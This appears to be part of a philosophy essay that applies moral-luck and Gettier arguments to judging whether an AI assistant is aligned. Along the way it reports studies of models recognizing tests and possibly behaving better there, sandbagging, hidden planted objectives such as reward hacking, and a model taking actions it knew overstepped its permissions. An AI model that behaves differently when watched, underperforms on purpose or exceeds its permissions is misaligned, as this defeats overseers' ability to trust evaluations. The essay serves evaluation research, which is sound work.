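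Applied to the clinic, the four views give these verdicts on whether an assistant's good placements are non-accidental in the relevant sense:

| Assistant | Arpaly and Markovits | Sliwa | Isserow | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts by letter length | No | No | No | No |
| Sorts by urgency, whatever the clinic wants | Yes | No | Yes, if it has good grounds | No |
| Sorts by urgency because the clinic wants this | Yes | Yes, if it knows this | Yes, if it has good grounds | Yes, if it weighs the clinic's other aims |

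All four would reject the letter-sorter even if the doctors' habits never changed. They disagree about a system that has the intended goal but no further concern for what the people responsible want. That concern, like sensitivity to intentions, matters more in a general assistant than in a tool with one job.

Isserow's requirement of justified belief is hard to apply to software because she means justification from the agent's own point of view. She would deny credit to someone whose moral beliefs were reliably true if their success seemed to them a complete accident. A simple booking program may have no such point of view. A language model that can state its reasons and revise them is a better candidate for having one, though the reasons it states may not be the ones it acted on.

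### A coin toss instead of a rabbi

Gettier cases about morality let us test whether moral worth requires knowledge. In *Moral Worth in Gettier Cases*, Sinhababu (2024) describes Ava and Beth, who have each borrowed a weapon from William. William pounds furiously on Ava's door and demands his weapon back. Unsure what to do, she texts her rabbi, an excellent moral adviser, to ask whether returning it would be right. He answers "No", and she keeps the weapon.

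William then goes to Beth's door, and Beth sends the rabbi the same message. But a thief has just stolen the rabbi's phone. The thief flips a coin, which comes up tails, and replies "No". Beth believes the rabbi has answered, and she keeps the weapon too.

Beth has a justified true belief that she shouldn't return the weapon, but she doesn't know it, because she would have received the opposite advice if the coin had landed heads. Sliwa's account therefore gives her action less moral worth than Ava's. Sinhababu finds this implausible because the two women faced the same problem, sought advice in the same way and had equally good reason to trust the answer. Ava also only narrowly avoided Beth's situation, since the thief could have taken the phone a little earlier. Sinhababu concludes that a stranger's theft can deprive someone of knowledge without reducing the moral worth of her action.

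Huang (2025), in *Is Moral Knowledge Necessary for Moral Worth?*, replies that whether the women deserve credit depends on how they treat the advice. If they accept it without reflection, they hand their moral responsibility to someone else, and neither deserves credit. Huang compares them to people who always follow the suggestions of an all-knowing moral AI. If they ask for reasons, they will soon expose a thief who is only flipping coins. A thief who can explain the answer well enough to pass as the rabbi may know as much about morality as the rabbi, in which case Beth might be right to trust him.

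The first half of this reply is a problem for Sliwa, because it also denies credit to Ava, who has moral knowledge on Sliwa's account. Huang could give up the claim that knowledge is enough for moral worth and keep only the claim that it is necessary. The second half changes the story, in which Beth has an angry man at her door and time for only one message. A thief could also flip a coin and then think of a plausible reason for whichever answer came up. Sinhababu's case still works if it is reasonable for Beth to rely on a trusted adviser in an emergency, as it seems to be.

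An AI system can be in Beth's position. Suppose an assistant whose goal matches the clinic's asks the duty doctor about an unclear referral, and an intruder in the messaging system answers at random. The answer happens to be right, so the assistant places the patient correctly. That placement was lucky even given the assistant's goal, so the counterpart of veritic luck needs a narrower description than "luck given the goal". Luck counts against a system's alignment when it makes up for a difference between the system's goal and the intended one. Here it only made up for bad information, which is a fault in the clinic's messaging system.

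Sinhababu's conclusion doesn't help the letter-sorter, whose own goal has a fault that the doctors' habits luckily make up for. Beth's luck came from something outside her, and her motives didn't need to be different.

### Moral performance and moral competence

Researchers now draw a similar distinction for language models. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, set out how to test whether models are morally competent. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of co-author Joshua May's university, moral performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that gives good advice because the advice resembles what people usually say would show moral performance without moral competence, much like the shopkeeper.

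Haas and colleagues call the main obstacle to testing this the facsimile problem. As *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes it, nothing in a language model's design guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer seems to express. A model may have been trained on the standard dilemmas and people's comments on them, so Haas and colleagues want new questions whose familiar-looking answers are wrong. They also want tests that vary one detail at a time. A competent model should respond to details that matter morally, such as whether a lie to a spouse was told to arrange a surprise party, and ignore those that don't, such as whether it was told on a Monday or a Tuesday.

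The clinic could test its assistant by rewriting each referral at half the length without leaving out any medical facts. An assistant that responded to urgency would make the same placements as before, but one that sorted by the length of the letter would start moving patients to the wrong list.

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* instead challenges the steps of a model's argument one by one, on the assumption that imitated reasoning should break down. This may catch poor imitations. But Chacón Sartori's experiments on speeding up programs showed that the quality of a model's explanation does not always match the success of its action, and a model could also become good at defending conclusions it reached some other way.

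### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, suspected that the usual tests make the task easier for models by identifying the morally relevant facts for them. In real situations, an agent first has to notice those facts itself. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers and found that the vast majority used ready-made scenarios that highlight the morally relevant facts.

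Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments. In both, language models and people without philosophical training read 12 scenarios. For each one, they were asked to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach an overall judgment, and say what further information would help. The researchers selected the best human answer for each scenario. Other people with no special expertise then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

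The first experiment used published scenarios, three from each of four earlier papers, and 590 assessors. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any task, and most did better on some. For the second, the researchers chose 30 stories from an unpublished collection of 351 and had GPT-4o rewrite them, for example by removing morally loaded language, so that the relevant facts were mixed with irrelevant details. An expert in moral philosophy picked the best 12. The researchers also added answers from professional philosophers, and 586 new assessors made the comparisons.

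Kilov and colleagues report scores on a logarithmic scale, which convert into how often assessors would prefer a model's answer to the human one. These are the rates for identifying the relevant features, where 50% would mean no preference:

| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
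| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse than people at weighing the features in the new scenarios. No model differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching a judgment. Gemini was better than people at identifying what further information would help.

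The pattern fits the worry that the models had relied on the scenarios to show what mattered. The effect is modest, however, since even at the largest deficit assessors would prefer Claude's answer about two times in five. The second experiment also used different assessors and human answers, and its scenarios were new to the models, so irrelevant detail may not fully explain the result. Assessors also did not rate the philosophers' answers above those of ordinary people on any task. Either training in philosophy did not improve answers to these problems, or the assessors were poor at recognizing better answers, which would make their judgments of the models less informative too.

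All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and later evidence is more favorable. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) reexamined a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had written marking schemes listing what a good analysis should mention. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro earned between 68% and 72% of the available marks when they discussed 100 of the dilemmas. But when Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write marking schemes themselves, as the philosophers had, the models' schemes covered between 84% and 89% of what the philosophers had listed and included many relevant points the philosophers had missed.

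Zhu and Lazar conclude that the earlier test asked for the wrong thing, because a person who discusses a dilemma well doesn't list every consideration. Their own result is also limited. Four much smaller models, one with only 3 billion parameters, covered between 81% and 86% of the considerations, which suggests that listing them is easy for language models. The result doesn't show how well models would pick out the few considerations that matter in a long, messy case. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* goes further, concluding that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human.

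*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested whether nine frontier models act consistently when put in charge of tasks in three simulated scenarios. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak that seems to need immediate action, but it has been told to wait for legal review. The researchers described each scenario in five wordings with the same facts, and at five levels of seriousness. In the most extreme case, rewording alone changed how often a model took the action being tested by 99 percentage points. No model behaved coherently across all three scenarios.

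Libert and colleagues infer that such agents are not yet the kind of thing that can be aligned. This conclusion is too strong if alignment comes in degrees, since a model may waver in a close dilemma and still behave consistently in most of its work. But a model whose choice depends on how the dilemma is worded isn't acting on the morally relevant facts in that case, so any good choice it makes is accidental in the sense Isserow and Singh care about.

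Even a perfect score on all these tests wouldn't show that a model meets the competence condition, which can require moral concern as well as the ability to recognize what matters morally. A skilled con artist knows exactly which facts would trouble an honest person but isn't troubled by them himself. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that if moral competence requires motivation and concern for others, current language models don't have it. A model that aimed only at high marks from its grader could reason well about every dilemma and choose consistently in all of Libert and colleagues' scenarios.

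### Whether robustness forces competence

Perhaps a system that behaves well in enough different circumstances can't be relying on a simple proxy. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove a result of this kind in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). They model an environment as a network of variables that influence one another. An agent observes some of them and makes a decision, and a utility function scores the outcome. The agent's regret is how far its expected score falls short of the best possible one.

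The environment can then change through local interventions. Each intervention alters a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, such as fixing it or shifting it by a set amount. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent keeps its regret low under all mixtures of such interventions, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the variables that affect the score from the agent's choices. If its regret is zero, the model is exact.

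A simplified version of the clinic shows how choices can reveal such a model. Suppose a share *q* of patients have recovered since their doctors wrote, and the assistant knows *q* but not who has recovered. Let *p* be the probability that a patient with a long letter was urgent when the doctor wrote it. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the assistant should keep a patient with a long letter on the fast list as long as

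(1 − *q*)*p* > ½

If *p* is 0.99, the best choice changes when *q* passes about 49.5%, and if *p* is 0.8, it changes at 37.5%. Someone who gradually raises *q* and sees where the assistant switches its choice can therefore calculate the *p* it is acting on. Richens and Everitt combine many such switching points to recover the whole network.

The theorem holds for almost all environments of the kind the paper describes, but it excludes those in which a single policy is best under every change. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't influence the other variables that affect the score. The range of interventions it covers is far wider than any developer could test.

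Within those limits, the theorem supports part of the competence condition. The letter-sorter couldn't keep its regret low under all these changes, because the fixed-length form alone would make it fail. An assistant that could must in effect have learned how illness, doctors' habits and letters are connected, so its success would depend on understanding the clinic rather than on one convenient correlation.

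But the theorem is about an agent's model of the world, not its motives. It assumes that the agent scores well on a given utility function, whatever its reason. One assistant might want urgent patients seen first, and another might want high marks from the program that rates its bookings. As long as the program rewards correct placements, both assistants need the same causal model and will change their choice at the same value of *q*.

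Cases in which the program rewards the wrong placements would distinguish the two assistants, but developers can build such cases only where they can recognize a good placement without relying on the program. A thorough causal model would also make the second assistant better at noticing where developers can't do this, just as a shopkeeper who understands his customers well enough to profit in any market also knows which of them he could overcharge.

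## When an evaluator's verdict of alignment is itself lucky

Gettier's problem applies directly to an evaluator's verdict that a system is aligned, because the verdict is a belief and can be justified yet true only by luck. Applying the problem to the system's goal takes some adjustment, because goals are not true or false.

Suppose an evaluator at the clinic tests a new booking assistant with a program that compares its placements with the doctors' own. The program has worked for years, but because of a fault in last night's update, it now compares the assistant's placements with a copy of themselves, so every assistant gets a perfect score. This assistant does sort patients by urgency, as the clinic wants, and the evaluator concludes that it is aligned. She is right, and she had good reason to trust the program. But she doesn't know that the assistant is aligned, just as Russell's clock-watcher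 doesn't know the time.

Real evaluations also contain errors that no one notices at first. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and corrected the model's results on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, on September 22 because it had misconfigured the tests. The opposite error, flagging good behavior as bad, occurred at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search test transcripts for sabotage. People checked a sample of the transcripts it had flagged and found that all of them were false alarms.

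### Luck in the verdict and luck in the alignment

A verdict can be lucky whether or not the system's alignment is, so there are four combinations. To compare them, suppose the verdict is only that the assistant will place patients well at this clinic this month. That could be true even of the assistant that sorts by letter length. The verdict that the assistant has the goal the clinic intended would be false in that case, and a Gettier case requires a true belief.

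| | Secure verdict | Lucky verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Secure alignment** | The assistant sorts by urgency. The evaluator shortens the letters without removing any medical facts, and the placements stay the same. | The assistant sorts by urgency. The evaluator relies on the faulty program. |
| **Lucky alignment** | The assistant sorts by letter length. The evaluator has found this out and confirmed that the doctors won't change how they write. | The assistant sorts by letter length. The evaluator thinks it sorts by urgency, so she expects it to cope with the fixed-length form due next week. The partners then cancel the form. |

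Like Smith in Gettier's cases, the evaluator who expects the form starts from a false belief and infers a conclusion that an unrelated event makes true.

All four verdicts are true, and this month's patients do well in every case, but the evaluators will perform very differently afterwards. The evaluator who understands the letter-sorter knows when to stop using it. The evaluator with the faulty program has a better assistant, but she will approve the next one whatever it does. A clinic that buys a single assistant may prefer the better assistant, but an institute that approves hundreds of systems should prefer an evaluator who understands what she is approving.

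### Would the test have caught a misaligned system?

From here on, the verdict is the stronger one, that the system has the intended goal. Sensitivity and modal safety both apply to it:

- **Sensitivity:** if the system had been misaligned, the evaluator would not have judged it aligned.
- **Modal safety:** the evaluator could not easily have reached the same verdict about a misaligned system.

The verdict based on the faulty program isn't sensitive, since the program passes every assistant. Whether the verdict is modally safe depends on which assistants the evaluator could easily have been testing. If the developers chose this one from ten they had trained, nine of which sort by letter length, she could easily have approved a bad one. If their training method almost never produces a bad assistant, her verdict could not easily have been false, but that is because of the training method, not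 the test.

In terms of probability, sensitivity corresponds to a low pass rate among misaligned systems, and modal safety corresponds to a low share of misaligned systems among those that pass. The match is only rough, because an improbable possibility can still be near, as with winning a lottery.

Bayes' rule connects the two. Let *a* be the evaluator's confidence before the test that the system is aligned, *t* the pass rate for aligned systems, and *m* the pass rate for misaligned ones. After a pass, her confidence should be

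*at* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*m*)

Suppose she starts at 80% and aligned systems pass 99% of the time. Out of 1,000 systems like this one, 800 are aligned, and 792 of those pass. How much a pass should reassure her depends on the other 200:

| Pass rate for misaligned systems | Aligned systems that pass | Misaligned systems that pass | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 792 | 190 | 80.7% |
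| 10% | 792 | 20 | 97.5% |

If misaligned systems pass 95% of the time, the test is nearly worthless, even though aligned systems almost always pass it. A failure would be only slightly more informative than a pass. Eight aligned systems and ten misaligned ones would fail, so a failing system would still have a 44% chance of being aligned. With the stricter test, 180 of the 188 failing systems would be misaligned.

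Repeating a weak test helps only if the results are independent. If they are, and each test lets through 95% of misaligned systems, ten passes raise the evaluator's confidence from 80% to about 86%. But misaligned systems often pass repeated tests for the same reason each time. If every urgent patient in the old referrals has a long letter, testing the letter-sorter on ten batches shows hardly more than testing it on one.

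An evaluator therefore most needs to know the pass rate for misaligned systems. That rate is also the hardest to measure, because she would need systems that she already knew were misaligned.

### Two goals that no test can separate

In the worst case, misaligned systems pass exactly as often as aligned ones, and a pass leaves the evaluator's confidence at 80%. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a theorem about when this happens. The theorem concerns "normative indistinguishability", in which two hypotheses about a system's alignment predict the same observations during testing.

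In the theorem, *h* is the history of an interaction so far, and *z* is any clue available to the system that correlates with being tested. Each hypothesis θ about the system's alignment implies a policy π_θ(*a* | *h*, *z*), which gives the probability of each action *a*. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. **Finite testing:** the evaluator observes behavior only on a finite set of histories, *H*_E.
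2. **Conditional behavior:** the possible hypotheses include some on which the system's behavior depends on *z*.
3. **Hidden divergence:** two of the hypotheses, θ and θ′, imply the same behavior on *H*_E but different behavior elsewhere.

So no behavioral test limited to *H*_E, however often it is repeated, can show whether θ or θ′ is true. The probability of a test transcript is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's messages and the system's replies, averaged over the clues the system might have had. The evaluator's messages have the same probabilities under both hypotheses, and by the third assumption so do the replies. Every transcript therefore has the same probability under θ as under θ′, and so does every score calculated from the transcripts.

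Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional because it depends on these assumptions, which might not hold. If a system could follow only very simple policies that ignored context, there might be no second hypothesis that fit the tests. The theorem does not imply that systems that pass are deceptive or that testing is useless.

The proof relies mostly on the third assumption, which already supposes that the two policies match wherever the evaluator looks. It does not need the second assumption. The letter-sorter, for instance, can match an urgency-sorter on the clinic's old records without recognizing anything as a test. But the second assumption gives a reason to expect such pairs even when the tests are varied, because a system that can tell tests from real use can behave differently in real use alone.

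A simulation in the same work shows how large the difference can be. An agent must cross a grid that contains deadly lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge during testing, but only half the time in use. One agent avoids the lava regardless, while another takes the safe route when there are plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut when there aren't. Santos-Grueiro ran each agent 100,000 times in each setting:

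| Agent | Failures in testing | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Depends on guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

The theorem does not establish how probable each hypothesis is. Both may fit every test while one is far more likely, given how the developers trained the system. One objection is that training favors simple policies, and a policy with a special rule for tests is more complicated than one without. Santos-Grueiro answers with an experiment on a small language model. About 1,500 training examples were enough to make it give one harmless label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated, and another when told that it was in ordinary use. Because Santos-Grueiro taught the model this distinction deliberately, the experiment shows that a model can learn such a policy, but not that ordinary training is likely to produce one.

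A second result in the same work is more encouraging. Let *I* be the amount of information that the system's observations carry about whether it is in a test, and let *V* be the largest difference between testing and use in the probability of any behavior. If testing and use are equally likely beforehand, then

*V* ≤ √(2*I*)

If *I* is 0.005 nats (a unit of information), *V* is at most 0.1. A behavior that never appears in testing could then appear in at most 10% of cases in real use, whatever the system's goal. If the system can tell the two settings apart perfectly, the formula puts no limit on the difference. Evaluators can therefore make a verdict more secure by making tests resemble real use.

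### Models that recognize tests

Current models can often tell evaluations from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of both and asked them which was which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random evaluation as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

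These scores measure how well a model can recognize a test when asked, but a model with that ability may not consider the possibility unprompted. Souly and colleagues measured how often models brought it up themselves. They placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

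Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. They add that they might have missed a model with a tendency to sabotage, since it might sabotage only when confident that no one would notice. So they don't know how often a misaligned system would pass.

They also tried to make the tests more realistic, comparing them with records of the institute's own coding sessions. When the simulation contained ordinary coding tasks, most models did no better than chance at telling it from the real sessions, and the best was right 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios still stood out. This may be partly unavoidable, because the tasks themselves are suspicious. But if a model would be just as suspicious of the same task in real use, its behavior in the test is still a good guide to its behavior in real use.

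A model that never mentions being tested may still have noticed. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six open models and found in each a simple pattern that separated benchmark questions from real users' messages, with a score above 0.7 on the scale Li and colleagues used. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no indication that it suspected a test, and the pattern hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention testing. Benchmark questions also differ from users' messages in style and subject, so the pattern may partly reflect those differences.

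It is harder to show that models behave better because they recognize a test. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 showed awareness of being evaluated for alignment in 14% of samples. Deception was less common where awareness was more common, but Apollo found that differences between its test environments explained the pattern. Some environments produced more awareness and less deception than others, but there was no consistent link within a single environment. Apollo withdrew its claim that the correlation was clear evidence of GPT-5 behaving well because it recognized the test, though it still couldn't rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in tests than elsewhere.

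Experiments that change a model's internal activity give stronger evidence of cause and effect. Li and colleagues cite several in which altering activity related to test awareness changed how safely a model behaved. In one of these, Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing the relevant features raised misaligned behavior from 0% to between 1% and 9%, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Such changes can also disturb other things in a model, so reduced awareness may not account for the whole increase.

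Developers' verdicts now have to account for models recognizing tests. In September 2026, OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its evidence included a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as Sol. Apollo also tested Astra before its release and, according to the AI news publication Transformer, concluded that the model's low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence" either way, because it so often recognized the tests.

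Comparing two models doesn't avoid the problem. If Astra recognizes more tests than Sol, fewer flags could mean that it has better goals, is better at noticing tests, or both. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. None of this is evidence that Astra is misaligned. It may be as good as OpenAI believes, in which case the verdict is true, but the tests Apollo describes can't make that verdict secure.

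### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can study how often misaligned systems pass evaluation by training models to have a particular fault and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model trained to pursue reward hacking as a hidden objective and to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that examined the model found the objective. This shows that auditors can find such an objective, but one model and four teams are too few to estimate how often they would.

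AuditBench provides a much larger sample. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to admit to it. The auditor, an AI agent, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses at the hidden behavior. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

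The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best additional tool, which used another model to write varied opening text for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined or altered a model's internal activity helped with some targets but never did as well as the best behavioral tools. One that breaks internal activity into recognizable features raised the success rate for a hidden bias against AI regulation from 1 in 16 runs to 8 in 16. Trying to steer models toward honesty lowered the agent's overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models then reported faults they didn't have.

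How the researchers trained a model mattered as much as the tool. The agent's average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, the agent did worse with most tools than with conversation alone.

If the evaluator used these audits as her test, a 58% success rate would mean that 42% of misaligned systems went undetected. If she again started at 80% confidence and 99% of aligned systems passed, a clean audit would raise her confidence to about 90%. The 99% is an assumption, because AuditBench contains no models without a planted behavior and the agent had to make ten guesses whatever it found. Planted behaviors may also be easier to find than a goal that develops during ordinary training, since researchers planted them with a small amount of narrow training.

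In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models to classify. Two of them sandbagged on some tests, meaning they did worse than they could have. The other three had odd but harmless habits. After up to 160 hours of work, the auditors caught one sandbagger, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

A verdict of misalignment can also be lucky. The auditors were right about the sandbagger they caught, but they would probably have flagged it even if it had been harmless. In a further phase, when they could also train the models, they found the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

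Training on a single correctly answered test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance every time. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Developers could remove sandbagging this way without knowing whether it was there. However, Taylor and colleagues studied hidden ability rather than hidden goals, and they could not estimate error rates from ten models and one team of auditors.

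Santos-Grueiro sees internal evidence as the most natural way around the theorem, since two hypotheses that predict the same answers may still predict different internal activity. In the clinic, an engineer might find that the assistant's internal activity depends on the number of words in a letter and not on its content. But Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current tools can give robust guarantees, and the proof would still apply to any two hypotheses that also predicted the same internal measurements.

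Evidence from a model's internal activity can already distinguish between explanations that fit the same behavior. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes reckless or destructive actions that the model sometimes took to achieve what a user wanted. A model that misunderstood its permissions might have acted the same way, but Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5's internal activity indicated that it was aware at the time that it was overstepping.

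### How much proof to ask for

Even a good test leaves some doubt, so evaluators need a standard for how much is acceptable. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety research should have a stricter standard than other AI research. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, and one clear demonstration may be enough, but safety researchers have to show that a system won't do something, even in situations they haven't tried.

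To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, an evaluator needs about 3,000 independent tests without a failure (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%). Commercial aviation's design target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which would take about three billion hours without such a failure to confirm by the same method. Navaie mentions this target only as an analogy, because nobody has the data to set such a number for alignment. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use, which is doubtful if the system can recognize tests.

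Navaie therefore recommends severe tests, an idea from Karl Popper and Deborah Mayo. A claim gains support by passing a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. Requiring a severe test is close to requiring a sensitive verdict. The faulty program at the clinic is not a severe test, however many assistants pass it.

Navaie also wants the strength of the evidence to match how severe and irreversible a failure would be. A confidence of 97.5% leaves a 1 in 40 chance of misalignment, which may be acceptable in a booking assistant but not in one that also sets drug doses. Because no finite set of tests can fully establish the safety of a general-purpose system, Navaie instead proposes rules that would make safety claims easy for other people to check.

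Other people seldom seem to check the central claims of alignment papers. In a pilot study of ten such papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim, although nine discussed their own limitations. Only one person coded the papers, and the sample was so small that the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%.

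Independent checking would make lucky verdicts rarer, but only if the second team's method could fail differently from the first team's. If the clinic's evaluator asked a colleague to confirm her result and he ran the same faulty program, he would get another perfect score. If he instead read 50 of the referrals himself and compared his judgments with the assistant's placements, his check would not depend on the program.

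## Whether luck matters if the behavior is good

If a clinic's booking assistant gives an urgent patient an early appointment, he sees the doctor equally soon whether it picked him for his urgency or for the length of his referral letter. If lucky alignment produces the same good behavior, what does it lack? Philosophers since Plato have asked the same question about true beliefs.

### The road to Larissa

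In Plato's *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates imagines two guides to the city of Larissa. One has traveled the road and knows it. The other has never been there but has a correct opinion about which road to take. Socrates says the second will be just as good a guide as the first. His companion Meno suggests that the man who knows will always find the way, while the other will find it only sometimes. Socrates replies that someone with a correct opinion will also go right for as long as the opinion stays correct.

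Socrates explains why people still prize knowledge more by comparing correct opinions to the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which ran away unless somebody tied them down. A correct opinion is as useful as knowledge while it lasts, but it soon leaves a person's mind. Working out why it is true ties it down and turns it into knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* illustrates this with a road that at first seems to lead the wrong way. A traveler who knows the road is more likely to keep going than one with only a correct opinion, who might lose confidence and turn back.

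The assistant that sorts by letter length has the reverse problem. Its goal of putting long letters first stays the same because its parameters do, but once the doctors adopt the fixed-length form, length no longer indicates urgency. The connection between the assistant's goal and what the clinic wants needs to be secured, since making the goal itself more stable would not help.

Later in the dialogue, Socrates says that statesmen such as Themistocles governed by correct opinion rather than knowledge, which is why they could not make other people like themselves. Developers who train ten assistants and happen to pick the one that sorts by urgency are in a similar position, because they have an excellent assistant but don't know how to make another.

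### A good espresso from a bad machine

Plato's answer depends on opinions not lasting. If a true belief does last, it is harder to say what knowledge would add. Zagzebski, in *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good*, argues that many modern theories cannot explain what it adds. Suppose knowledge is true belief from a reliable source. Reliability is good only when the product is good, so it seems to add nothing to a belief that is already true, just as a good cup of espresso tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine. Philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the value of having a true belief seems to swamp any value in having got it reliably.

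Zagzebski points out that the machine's other merits, such as working properly or deserving credit for the coffee, don't make the coffee any better. Her solution is to stop treating beliefs as products. She argues that knowing is related to the knower as an act is to the person who performs it, and a good motive, such as love of truth, can make an act better. This solution doesn't help much with a booking assistant, because its placements are products.

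Other philosophers reject the argument itself. J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis extend it to false beliefs. If reliability adds nothing to a true belief because it is only a means to truth, then by the same reasoning it adds nothing to a false one. Since every belief is either true or false, justification would never make a belief better, which is hard to accept. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen point out that a thing's history can make it more valuable. People would pay more for a dress that belonged to Princess Diana than for an exact copy. Likewise, a true belief might be more valuable because of where it came from, though a clinic is unlikely to value an assistant for its history in this way.

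A simpler reply is that reliable sources have practical benefits. The espresso argument compares two cups of coffee that have already been made. A clinic choosing an AI assistant has to decide before it can see how the assistant will behave in the future, so it has a reason to prefer a reliable one.

### If the luck lasts

How much the choice of machine matters depends on how long the luck will last. If the doctors have a 2% chance of adopting the form each year, the letter-sorter's luck has about an 82% chance of lasting ten years (0.98¹⁰) and a 55% chance of lasting thirty.

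Now suppose the luck is permanent. The letter-sorter works at the clinic whose insurer requires extra pages for every urgent referral, and the insurer will never change this rule. An assistant that sorted by urgency would make the same placements, so no patient would ever be better off with one assistant than with the other.

The urgency-sorter would still leave the clinic freer. With the letter-sorter, the clinic can't shorten its letters or send the assistant to another branch without putting patients at risk. Somebody at the clinic also has to understand that risk, because a manager who believes the assistant sorts by urgency has no reason to keep the extra pages.

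If the clinic understands all this and never wants to change anything, it is hard to say what it would lose by keeping the assistant that sorts its letters. The assistant would still be misaligned under a motivational definition of alignment, but that would no longer give the clinic a reason to replace it.

### Honesty and "schmonesty"

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that even very powerful systems could be safe with motives that differ from the intended ones. He is responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect training to produce a tangle of strange drives that happen to lead to well-rewarded behavior. They argue that a superintelligent system with such drives would take over and create a world that humans would find worthless. Carlsmith thinks the strange drives are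 plausible but denies that they make disaster inevitable.

According to Carlsmith, how exact a system's motives need to be depends on what people use it for. If they let it reshape the whole future to suit its own long-term aims, those aims must be almost exactly right, because extreme optimization magnifies small errors. But developers could build a system that follows instructions and rejects "rogue" options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. Its motives would then matter most on dangerous inputs, situations that give it a real opportunity to go rogue. It would have to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, and even there it could behave oddly as long as it did nothing catastrophic.

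To illustrate this, he imagines two AIs that differ only in that one cares about honesty and the other about "schmonesty", a different concept that led to the same behavior throughout training. Suppose the first AI is safe partly because it won't lie even when lying would increase its power. Carlsmith argues that the second may be safe too, if schmonesty also agrees with honesty in the new situations that matter. People's concepts of honesty differ in the same way. Bob and Sally might disagree about some far-fetched cases, but someone who trusts Sally to be honest in an unusual situation need not expect Bob to be dishonest there.

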